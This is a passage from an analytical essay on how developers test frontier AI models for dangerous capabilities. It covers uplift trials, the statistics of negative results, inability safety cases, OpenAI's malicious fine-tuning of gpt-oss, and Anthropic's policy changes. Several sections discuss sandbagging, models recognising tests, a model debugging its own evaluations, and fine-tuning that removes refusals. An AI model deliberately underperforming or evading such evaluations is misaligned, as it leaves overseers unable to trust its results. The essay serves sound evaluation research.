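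The interval is wide because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and had enrolled enough people for 90 per cent power to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. They calculated that, at the success rate observed without AI, the trial had only 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 per cent power to detect a tripling.

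There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and they took about six days less on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference in success was statistically significant (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks without correcting for multiple tests, and four independent tests have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Partial progress is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the few people who finished. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step.

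Participants did not always use the models as effectively as they could have, and they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The results also concern models from mid-2025, so they can't rule out dangerous capabilities in later ones.

A study of work done at a computer, published the same month, had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the laboratory trial's. Both findings can be right, because a model may explain a procedure well to someone who still can't carry it out. A developer that cited only the laboratory trial would leave out strong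 evidence that models help with the parts of the work that aren't physical.

### What a negative result does to the probability

A developer can't learn from a p-value how likely a model is to be dangerous. Bayesian methods can estimate this probability, but the developer has to start with an estimate, called a prior, and update it with the evidence.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model doubles novices' success rate, and otherwise expects it to give no help. It runs the trial with 20 people per group, which has 40 per cent power, and finds nothing significant. That result had a 60 per cent chance of occurring if the model was dangerous and a 95 per cent chance if it wasn't. The updated probability of danger is

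(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14.

The negative result lowered the estimate only from 20 to 14 per cent. With 100 people per group and 93 per cent power, the same result would lower it to about 2 per cent. Even then, filters that are worth adding at any probability above 1 per cent would still be justified.

A negative result is evidence of absence to the extent that the trial would have found an effect if there were one, so the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is a little too strong. The bleeding trial had a 5 per cent chance of a significant result if the treatments differed and about the same chance of a false alarm if they didn't, so the researchers learned almost nothing from its negative result. Better trials can give strong evidence of absence. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 findings of no effect from a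 leading medical journal and found that the evidence for absence was generally strong, though it varied.

Hong and colleagues also used a Bayesian model to combine the results from all five tasks in their study, including a basic test of measuring liquids. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and prior are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in that interval. They estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these figures imply about a 13 per cent chance that AI at least doubles the success rate. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities like this one.

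The method's weakness is that people may choose different priors. In the invented example, a developer that started at 2 per cent instead of 20 would end at about 1 per cent even after the small trial, and might leave the filters off without having learned much. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking the developer to state its prior before the trial, or to show how the conclusion changes under a higher one.

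### Rules that favour one error over the other

Recent guidance on AI trials differs on which mistake to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so safety trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. They want at least 95 per cent power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and equivalence tests whenever a result is not significant. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold uplift. That is too high for a developer that considers any uplift above 2.8-fold unacceptable, because a trial just large enough to detect a fivefold uplift could easily miss a threefold one.

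*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, partly because so many published findings in other fields have failed to replicate. In the invented trial with 100 people per group, the power to detect a doubling would then fall from 93 to about 70 per cent. A stricter level therefore makes a dangerous model easier to clear if the trial has to show that the model helps, but harder to clear if the trial has to show that the uplift is below a margin. Guidance that recommends a significance level without specifying the null hypothesis could have either effect.

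Amazon put the burden of proof on showing uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with its help the next day. For the uplift to count as "material", experts' ratings on at least one measure had to rise by at least 10 per cent of the scale in both comparisons. Both increases also had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance level in proportion to the number of tests.

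Only the radiological plans met these conditions, and Amazon added safeguards in that field before release. In the other three fields, the finding of no material uplift does not show that the uplift was small. If a model's true effect on some measure were exactly 10 per cent of the scale, the measured effect would fall below 10 per cent about half the time by chance, and the other conditions would make missing the effect even more likely. Using many measures partly offsets this, since any one of them could meet the conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections like Bonferroni's can hide real risks, and recommend reporting results both with and without them.

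*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues instead that rules about statistical power matter less in descriptive studies, where researchers watch how people work with AI rather than test a hypothesis. Such studies can show where novices get stuck, but a developer that must rule out an uplift still needs an upper limit on its size. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what their uplift trials have enough power to show. For Opus 4, that would have meant telling readers that a trial with about nine people per group had little chance of excluding an uplift of 2.8 if the true uplift was close to that.

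Large trials are also slow, and a developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with scores on cheaper automated tests, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Developers would run a new trial as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold. For now, there are few trials to base such predictions on, and most are too small to estimate uplift precisely.

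## What evidence can show that a model lacks a capability

Even a trial large enough to rule out a worrying uplift covers only the tasks that participants attempted. To conclude that a model couldn't help someone build a weapon, a developer also needs reasons to believe that those were the right tasks, that the testers drew out the model's full abilities, and that nobody will make the model much more capable a month later. An inability argument combines such reasons into a structured case that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing.

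### The steps of the argument

In *Safety Cases*, a report on how developers could justify releasing advanced AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out a standard form for the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The argument must hold with every safeguard removed, as if anyone could download the model and run it without monitoring. They compared it to arguing that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. A developer that relies on its filters and monitoring is making what they call a control argument, in which the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail.

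Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a detailed version for cyberattacks. Together, the two accounts give an argument with five steps:

1. The developer has mapped the threats, including who might attack, how, and what help they would need.
2. The test tasks stand in for the real attack, so a model that fails them could not help with it.
3. The testers brought out the most the model can do.
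4. The model failed the tasks.
5. Later improvements will not close the gap.

In one example from Goemans and colleagues, the threat is a non-expert who uses a model to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. Capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of text, stand in for the real attack. The developer must show that the model does not raise a non-expert's score on these challenges to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. The case Anthropic had to make for Claude Opus 4 had a very similar structure.

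The argument needs all five steps, but only the fourth is a test result. The others are judgments about what the result means. Goemans and colleagues treated each step as either true or false, but suggested that developers could attach probabilities. If a developer were 90 per cent sure of each step, and the steps were independent, the chance that all five held would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each step. These are probabilities that the argument holds, not that the model is harmless, since a model may lack a capability even if the argument for this is flawed.

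### Missed threats and poor stand-ins

No developer can list every possible attack. Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest ones, arguing that a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. But governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know which are easiest. For attacks that nobody can foresee, their template relies on monitoring after release and on the developer being willing to lose money by withdrawing the model.

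Google DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much can depend on the first step, which is deciding what abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. The argument covered a model secretly working against its developer, not misuse by people. DeepMind argued that such a model could do severe harm only if it had both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human. Tests then suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

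Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. In 2012, faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. If a model can do that much damage with one bad change that its overseers accept, its failure on tests of stealth is not enough to show that it is safe.

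The reviewers also rated DeepMind's results as moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use. They applied the standard for a release decision, though it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the argument for one or published it only as research. Even so, results from a test of any dangerous capability can be weaker evidence about actual use than about performance on the test. Goemans and colleagues pointed out that developers also have a commercial reason to choose tasks that their models do badly on.

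### Precursor tests

A precursor test uses an easier task that any model with the dangerous capability should be able to do. Failing it is evidence that the model lacks the capability, just as someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. A model that passes may still lack the capability, since most people who can swim a length can't swim the Channel, but showing that takes other evidence.

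Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied this logic to AI research. Its checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, which a model would be expected to reach before it could do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic tested for this checkpoint in two ways.

One test consisted of 42 real software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. A model met the threshold if it solved more than half of them, averaged over ten runs. Claude Opus 4 averaged 16.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 15.4, so neither met it.

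In the other test, a model had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. A trial succeeded if the program scored at least 80 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed duplicates and false matches. To rule out the two-to-eight-hour skills, Anthropic required a success rate of no more than 20 per cent. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials (33 per cent) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28 per cent). Anthropic declared the test saturated and "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". With so few trials, Sonnet 4's true success rate could have been below 20 per cent, but ruling out the skills required evidence that it was.

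Passing one test did not mean that either model could do a wide range of long software tasks, let alone a researcher's job. If any model that could do those software tasks would have passed the other test, then failing it was logically enough to show that a model had not reached the checkpoint. Anthropic did not rely on this reasoning and went on to test the models' ability to do AI research, as its policy required once a model reached the checkpoint.

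Some of these harder tests were also close to losing their usefulness as evidence. In one, which involved making low-level code run faster, both models passed two versions of the task and failed only the hardest. Opus 4 also passed the threshold once when training a simulated four-legged robot. The models were still far from passing other tests. When writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, Opus 4 passed 64 per cent of the basic checks and 9 per cent of the advanced ones, against a threshold of 90 per cent.

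A developer choosing a precursor task has to trade safety against how long the task stays useful. If the task is much easier than the dangerous one, it leaves a wide safety margin, but models soon learn to do it. A harder task stays useful for longer, but a model that narrowly fails it may be close to having the dangerous capability. Each replacement task also tends to be slower and more expensive to run.

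Precursor tests rely on models acquiring skills in roughly the same order as people, but models don't always do so. Opus 4's best speed-up on the code task was more than 70-fold, compared with about 16-fold for Claude Sonnet 3.7, yet it scored below Sonnet 3.7 on another set of research tasks. A model with such uneven skills might fail a task that people find easier and still manage the dangerous one.

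### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that fails a task may still be able to do it with a better prompt, another tool or more training, whereas completing the task without cheating shows that it can. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model released in August 2025 with weights that anyone can download, scored zero on a set of long questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff, reports that the model beat the expert baseline after further training removed the refusals and made it better at biology.

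How hard testers need to try to elicit a capability depends on the attacker they want to represent. According to Goemans and colleagues, limited effort may be enough to represent a novice, but representing a sophisticated attacker requires the best known prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Even those may elicit less than a state could by training the model on its own secret database of software flaws.

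Clymer and colleagues recommended supervised fine-tuning, in which testers train the model on examples of people doing the task. If the model still fails, that is fairly strong evidence that it can't do the task. They considered failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning rewards successes the model happens to achieve, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning can also miss a capability, for instance if there are too few examples or the model would have done better with a different approach.

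Improvements after release raise a model's maximum capability further. A model might learn from its conversations with biologists, or an outsider might write better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to show a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and measuring how far below the real task's difficulty it starts to fail. Barrett and colleagues saw a more basic problem for DeepMind, which would be actively working to give its models some of the abilities whose absence made them safe. One such ability is a model's awareness of its situation, which makes it a better assistant.

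A model may also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a particular problem for developers trying to rule a capability out, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. They expected fine-tuning to expose a model that was holding back, unless its abilities had jumped far beyond those of its predecessors, and recommended watching for such jumps. An unexpectedly low score could also be a sign of sandbagging, but poor prompting produces low scores too.

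The evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the company's monitor missed most of the model's deliberate failures. Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 often wrote that it was being tested, and concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Neither finding shows that a model has chosen to hide a dangerous capability, but developers can no longer assume that models don't recognise tests or that monitors would notice deliberate failures. Barrett and colleagues counted the lack of proof against sandbagging among the main gaps in DeepMind's case.

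### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, since nobody can recall published weights. Wallace and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and who could train this model further but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

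The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. Early experiments had shown that it trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another model, OpenAI's o3, insert errors into real protocols for it to practise on. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

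The table compares the biology version with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, and with human experts.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about weapons | Lower | Above the baseline of 20% |
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | Above the 80th percentile (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Below the median (42%) |
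| Errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Below the 80th percentile (36.4%) |
| Four tests by SecureBio | Similar on average | Not reported |

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges. Like every other model tested, it could not break into any of five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably give away an attacker on a live system.

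According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after this training. OpenAI also argued that releasing it would add little danger, because other open models, such as DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, already came close on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those models, so an attacker could probably get more out of them than their scores suggest. That strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little danger, but it is not evidence that gpt-oss was safe. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could push open models past the High threshold.

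OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones. In response to the review, it added training data on protocol errors, created the test with unpublished protocols and tried stronger scaffolding.

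This was a much more serious attempt to find a model's limits than testing the version that refuses, but it still left gaps:

- The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which Clymer and colleagues had considered the weaker basis for a negative result. They tried supervised fine-tuning only in cybersecurity, where it helped little.
- OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and the researchers did not try putting it back. A comparison with o4-mini, trained on about twice as much biology data, suggested that adding more would not bring quick gains.
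- Many of the cybersecurity failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. Better scaffolding might fix such faults without teaching the model anything about hacking.

The comparison with o3 also offers limited reassurance. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss's weights, OpenAI had put extra safeguards on ChatGPT agent, partly because its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High in biology. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's automated tests. SecureBio's wider assessment found it less reliable than o3, and OpenAI's own tests mostly supported that finding. The evidence supports a finding that gpt-oss was below High in August 2025, but not by a wide margin in biology. Because the weights are public, an attacker can also use any better method developed later.

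### Whether tests can rule anything out

Some models are so weak that testers can rule out particular dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues gave the example of GPT-2, an early language model that often became incoherent within a paragraph. Nobody needs an elaborate test to conclude that it can't guide a novice through making a weapon. Taken literally, the Singapore Consensus is therefore too strong on this point. Its 2026 edition, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, keeps the 2025 edition's view that testers cannot yet exclude any particular dangerous capability.

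Developers have also ruled out capabilities in much more recent models, but the strength of their evidence has varied widely. Anthropic had reasonable grounds to conclude that Opus 4 could not substantially help a state weapons programme that had its own experts. That threshold was much higher than the one for helping novices, and the company had not determined that the model had reached even the lower one. OpenAI's cybersecurity finding on gpt-oss was fairly strong, because the model failed on every simulated network. Its biology finding was weaker, for the reasons above. The case that GPT-6 Astra lacked Critical capability in biology was weaker still, because it assumed that the model had tried to do well on the tests.

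The strong cases are those where the model was so far from the threshold that even a large testing error would not have changed the answer. The Singapore Consensus is right about models close to a threshold, which are the ones developers most need to test. Barrett and colleagues similarly concluded, from experience in other safety-critical industries, that testing a model's behaviour without understanding its inner workings cannot by itself give enough assurance for a release that could do severe harm.

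As models improve, fewer will be far below the thresholds. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a study of models that might manipulate people, predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail for this reason. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's argument to rely mainly on safeguards and finds that many of the objections would defeat an inability argument on its own. It says there is a strong case for dropping the inability part altogether.

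If a developer can no longer show that its model is incapable, it can argue that its filters and monitoring will prevent misuse, provided it keeps the weights secure. Anyone who downloads a published model can remove its safeguards, so a developer that publishes its weights has to find a way to stop people retraining the model for harm, or argue that society could withstand the misuse. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods.

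## When tests can show neither presence nor absence

By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that a model posed little risk, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity", and in February 2026 gave it as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy.

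Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial but still found the evidence ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. For example, Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published their laboratory results in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

A slow trial can rule a capability in for later models, even if its results come late, as long as the effect is large enough to see. If an old model greatly helps novices, a newer and stronger one almost certainly does too. But a slow trial can't rule the capability out for later models, because they may help a lot even if the old one helped little. Hong and colleagues' trial didn't rule the capability in or out.

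### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had the most trouble with its threshold for AI research, which is the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. In its system card for Opus 4.6, it reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests. The table gives the model's best results on five tasks and Anthropic's estimates of how long an expert would need to reach the bar for each.

| Task | Bar | Expert time | Opus 4.6 |
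|---|---|---|---|
| Making low-level code run faster | 300-fold | 40 hours | 427-fold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 4–8 hours | 34-fold |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 | 4 hours | 21.99 |
| Getting a weaker model to do better at a text-based task | Score of 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 |
| Writing a compiler (complex checks) | 90% | 40 hours | 65.8% |

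Opus 4.6 also failed the hardest version of a forecasting task and a set of 45 long software problems, where it solved 21.24 on average and needed more than 22.5. The software problems tested for the policy's lower checkpoint, so Anthropic could have treated them as a precursor test and counted the failure as ruling out the higher threshold too. It did not, which was sensible because the model fell short by only about one problem.

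The 427-fold speed-up came from an experimental scaffold, while the best result with Anthropic's standard scaffold was 190-fold. Changing the software around the model had more than doubled the speed-up, which Anthropic took as a sign that its tools were limiting the model. The tools could also have limited Opus 4.6 on the tasks it failed, so those failures were weak evidence of what it couldn't do.

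The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked whether there was a better than 50 per cent chance that three months of work on scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five because some of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view. Each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace a researcher.

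The follow-up may well have cleared up real misunderstandings, but Anthropic described contacting only the people whose answers counted against clearing the model. Anyone who said no because they had a harder threshold in mind would still have been counted as a no. The question was also poorly suited to ruling anything out, because a researcher who saw a 40 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could do the job would have answered no. Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would be too many.

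The reasons staff gave are better evidence than the count. They reported that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. But several thought that it had enough "raw power" for the job and that, with some guidance, it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day. The model they describe has specific weaknesses that better tools might or might not fix.

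METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It had access to non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim. METR also thought the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small size and how Anthropic had framed it.

Another problem with the evidence was that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 itself, under time pressure, to debug the testing software and analyse the results. A model with dangerous goals could have used this opportunity to make itself look less capable. Anthropic did not think using the model this way posed a significant risk, because it had found no sign that Opus 4.6 had such goals.

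Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone", with a weaker case for ruling the capability out than for any earlier model. It judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still did what the policy required for a model above it. It explained that it did not want to rely solely on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The policy required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that Anthropic had identified the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own and had reduced them to an acceptable level. That case, the *Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

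### The biology tests for Opus 4.6

For biological weapons, a model would reach the next threshold if it could substantially help a state programme. Opus 4 was clearly below the rule-out bar on four of the six computational biology tasks, but Opus 4.6 exceeded it on all six. Opus 4.6 also scored 60 per cent on the creative biology questions, compared with 14 per cent for PhD biologists who tried some of them. Anthropic concluded that its automated tests could no longer help rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and relied mainly on expert probing and two trials.

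In the first trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand to be concerned only if the difference was significant and some participants fully succeeded. The experts who graded the plans did not broadly judge any of them highly creative or likely to work. These conditions made "no dangerous capability" the default for this trial, although Anthropic's policy at the time had the opposite default.

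In the second trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic had originally treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, and those using the previous model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6. Both averages were above even the original threshold, so the change did not affect the outcome, but it made the margin look much more comfortable, since 5.6 is much closer to 4.5 than to 1.8. The higher failure count with Opus 4.6 may not mean it was less helpful than Opus 4.5, because its users had three days and the earlier group had four.

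Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the biology threshold, though less clearly than it would have liked. The doubt was similar in AI research, but Anthropic acted as if the model had reached the threshold only in that field, where the extra precaution was easier to take. It was a report the company had already promised to write. For biology, Anthropic had never specified the next level of safeguards, and they might have been very expensive.

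### Version 3 of the policy

Later that month, Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3.0 and its revisions, up to version 3.4 of July 2026, separate what the company promises to do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It wrote that it could not "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following its own recommendations.

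| Threshold in version 3.4 | What puts a model over it | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replacing scarce, world-leading specialists for a well-funded team | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers |
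| Sabotage by the model itself | It is "plausible" that the model could make a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe its abilities, the monitoring and the risk |
| Automated research | Anthropic determines that models could replace all its researchers, or that AI has dramatically sped up progress | Security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review |

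The standard of proof varies from row to row. An ambiguous result puts a model over the threshold for sabotage, where the danger only has to be plausible, but leaves it below the threshold for automated research, where Anthropic has to reach a positive finding.

The research finding would also be hard to make. One way to reach the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that two years' worth of progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In July 2026, Anthropic added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

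The policy no longer includes the old threshold, which was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had written only weeks before the change that models would probably cross it in the near future. Part of the duty attached to it remains, because the sabotage threshold still requires an account of the risk from a model with harmful goals.

### From thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. The company has to describe the possible threats, its tests and its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It also has to disclose noteworthy cases in which its practice fell short of what it had described. If Anthropic thinks the industry's models pose a high risk, it has to say so even if its own contribution is small.

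In one respect, this is more than the old policy demanded. A report on the level of risk can show that the danger is growing, even in a year when a company that checked only whether a model had crossed a threshold could keep publishing the same answer. Outsiders can also check the report's reasoning, as METR did.

But the reports do not replace the old default. Version 3.4 has no general rule that Anthropic must add safeguards or restrict a model when it can't make its case. The company must still present its evidence and explain its decision, but it can go ahead when the evidence is inconclusive, so for the higher thresholds it no longer bears the burden of proof. In practice, people who want stricter measures now have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who still make the final decision.

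For known weapons, Anthropic has kept the restrictive default by promising to maintain the protections. It has also promised to delay development until it can make the strong argument. This second promise applies only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model above the automated-research threshold and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The evidence requirement limits the promise, because companies rarely have clear evidence about their rivals' unreleased models.

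Outside review has similar limits. It is required only if a risk report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, doubtful cases do not require outside review, even though a second opinion would be most useful in them.

### Arguments over the change

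Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, supported the change. The company mainly argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also thought that some of the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

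That is a serious argument against a promise to pause unilaterally, and admitting the problem was better than hiding it behind easy definitions. The zone of ambiguity is a much weaker reason for giving up a restrictive default, because a default is meant for ambiguous results. By Anthropic's own account, it had applied the relevant safeguards when it was unsure, and they had proved affordable. It complained that uncertain results were a poor way to persuade other companies and governments to act. The rule for Anthropic's own models became a problem because of the cost of the next set of safeguards.

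*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes a mixed view. It notes that Anthropic now only recommends to the industry some measures it had previously committed to itself. It also describes what the company still promises whatever its competitors do, including the ASL-3 protections.

Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle was flexibility. Flexibility has some value when tests go out of date within months, as Anthropic's did. But a promise to be cautious under uncertainty is useful to outsiders only if the company must keep it when uncertainty arises.

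### Decisions after February 2026

Anthropic first applied the new policy to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It judged that the model had not crossed the automated-research threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic surveyed 18 staff but relied most on its own daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. It conceded that the basis for this judgment was hard to make clear to outsiders. People who work with a model every day may know its limits better than any test can show, but others cannot check their impressions.

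In May, Anthropic redefined the novel-weapons threshold. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the threshold had previously covered significant help to threat actors in general. A model now reaches it only if it can substitute for the rare experts whose skills are the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic said the revision tracked the real threat better. Mowshowitz called the new threshold "strictly harder" to reach and doubted that a shortage of top experts was the only barrier that mattered.

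When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it judged the model to be below the novel-weapons threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the earlier wording, saying so would have come close to admitting that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic still heavily restricted what the public could do with the model. It later explained that it had deliberately launched Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, with almost all biology questions blocked, which went well beyond the protections on Opus 4. Anthropic thus acted more forcefully on doubtful evidence than before, even though it had weakened its obligation to do so. Users were well protected, but that protection depended on Anthropic choosing to continue it.

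Anthropic cleared some other models by comparison. It ruled out automated research for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, because the model had scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. That argument is sound if the judgment about Mythos 5 was right, but otherwise the clearance of Sonnet 5 loses its support too.

The August 2026 risk report shows the strengths and weaknesses of the new approach. Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company was also "less confident" because tests built from concrete tasks no longer captured its models' gains. It disclosed an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. A finding that no model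 had crossed a threshold would have conveyed none of this. But the policy does not require Anthropic to do anything differently when a risk goes from "very low" to "low".

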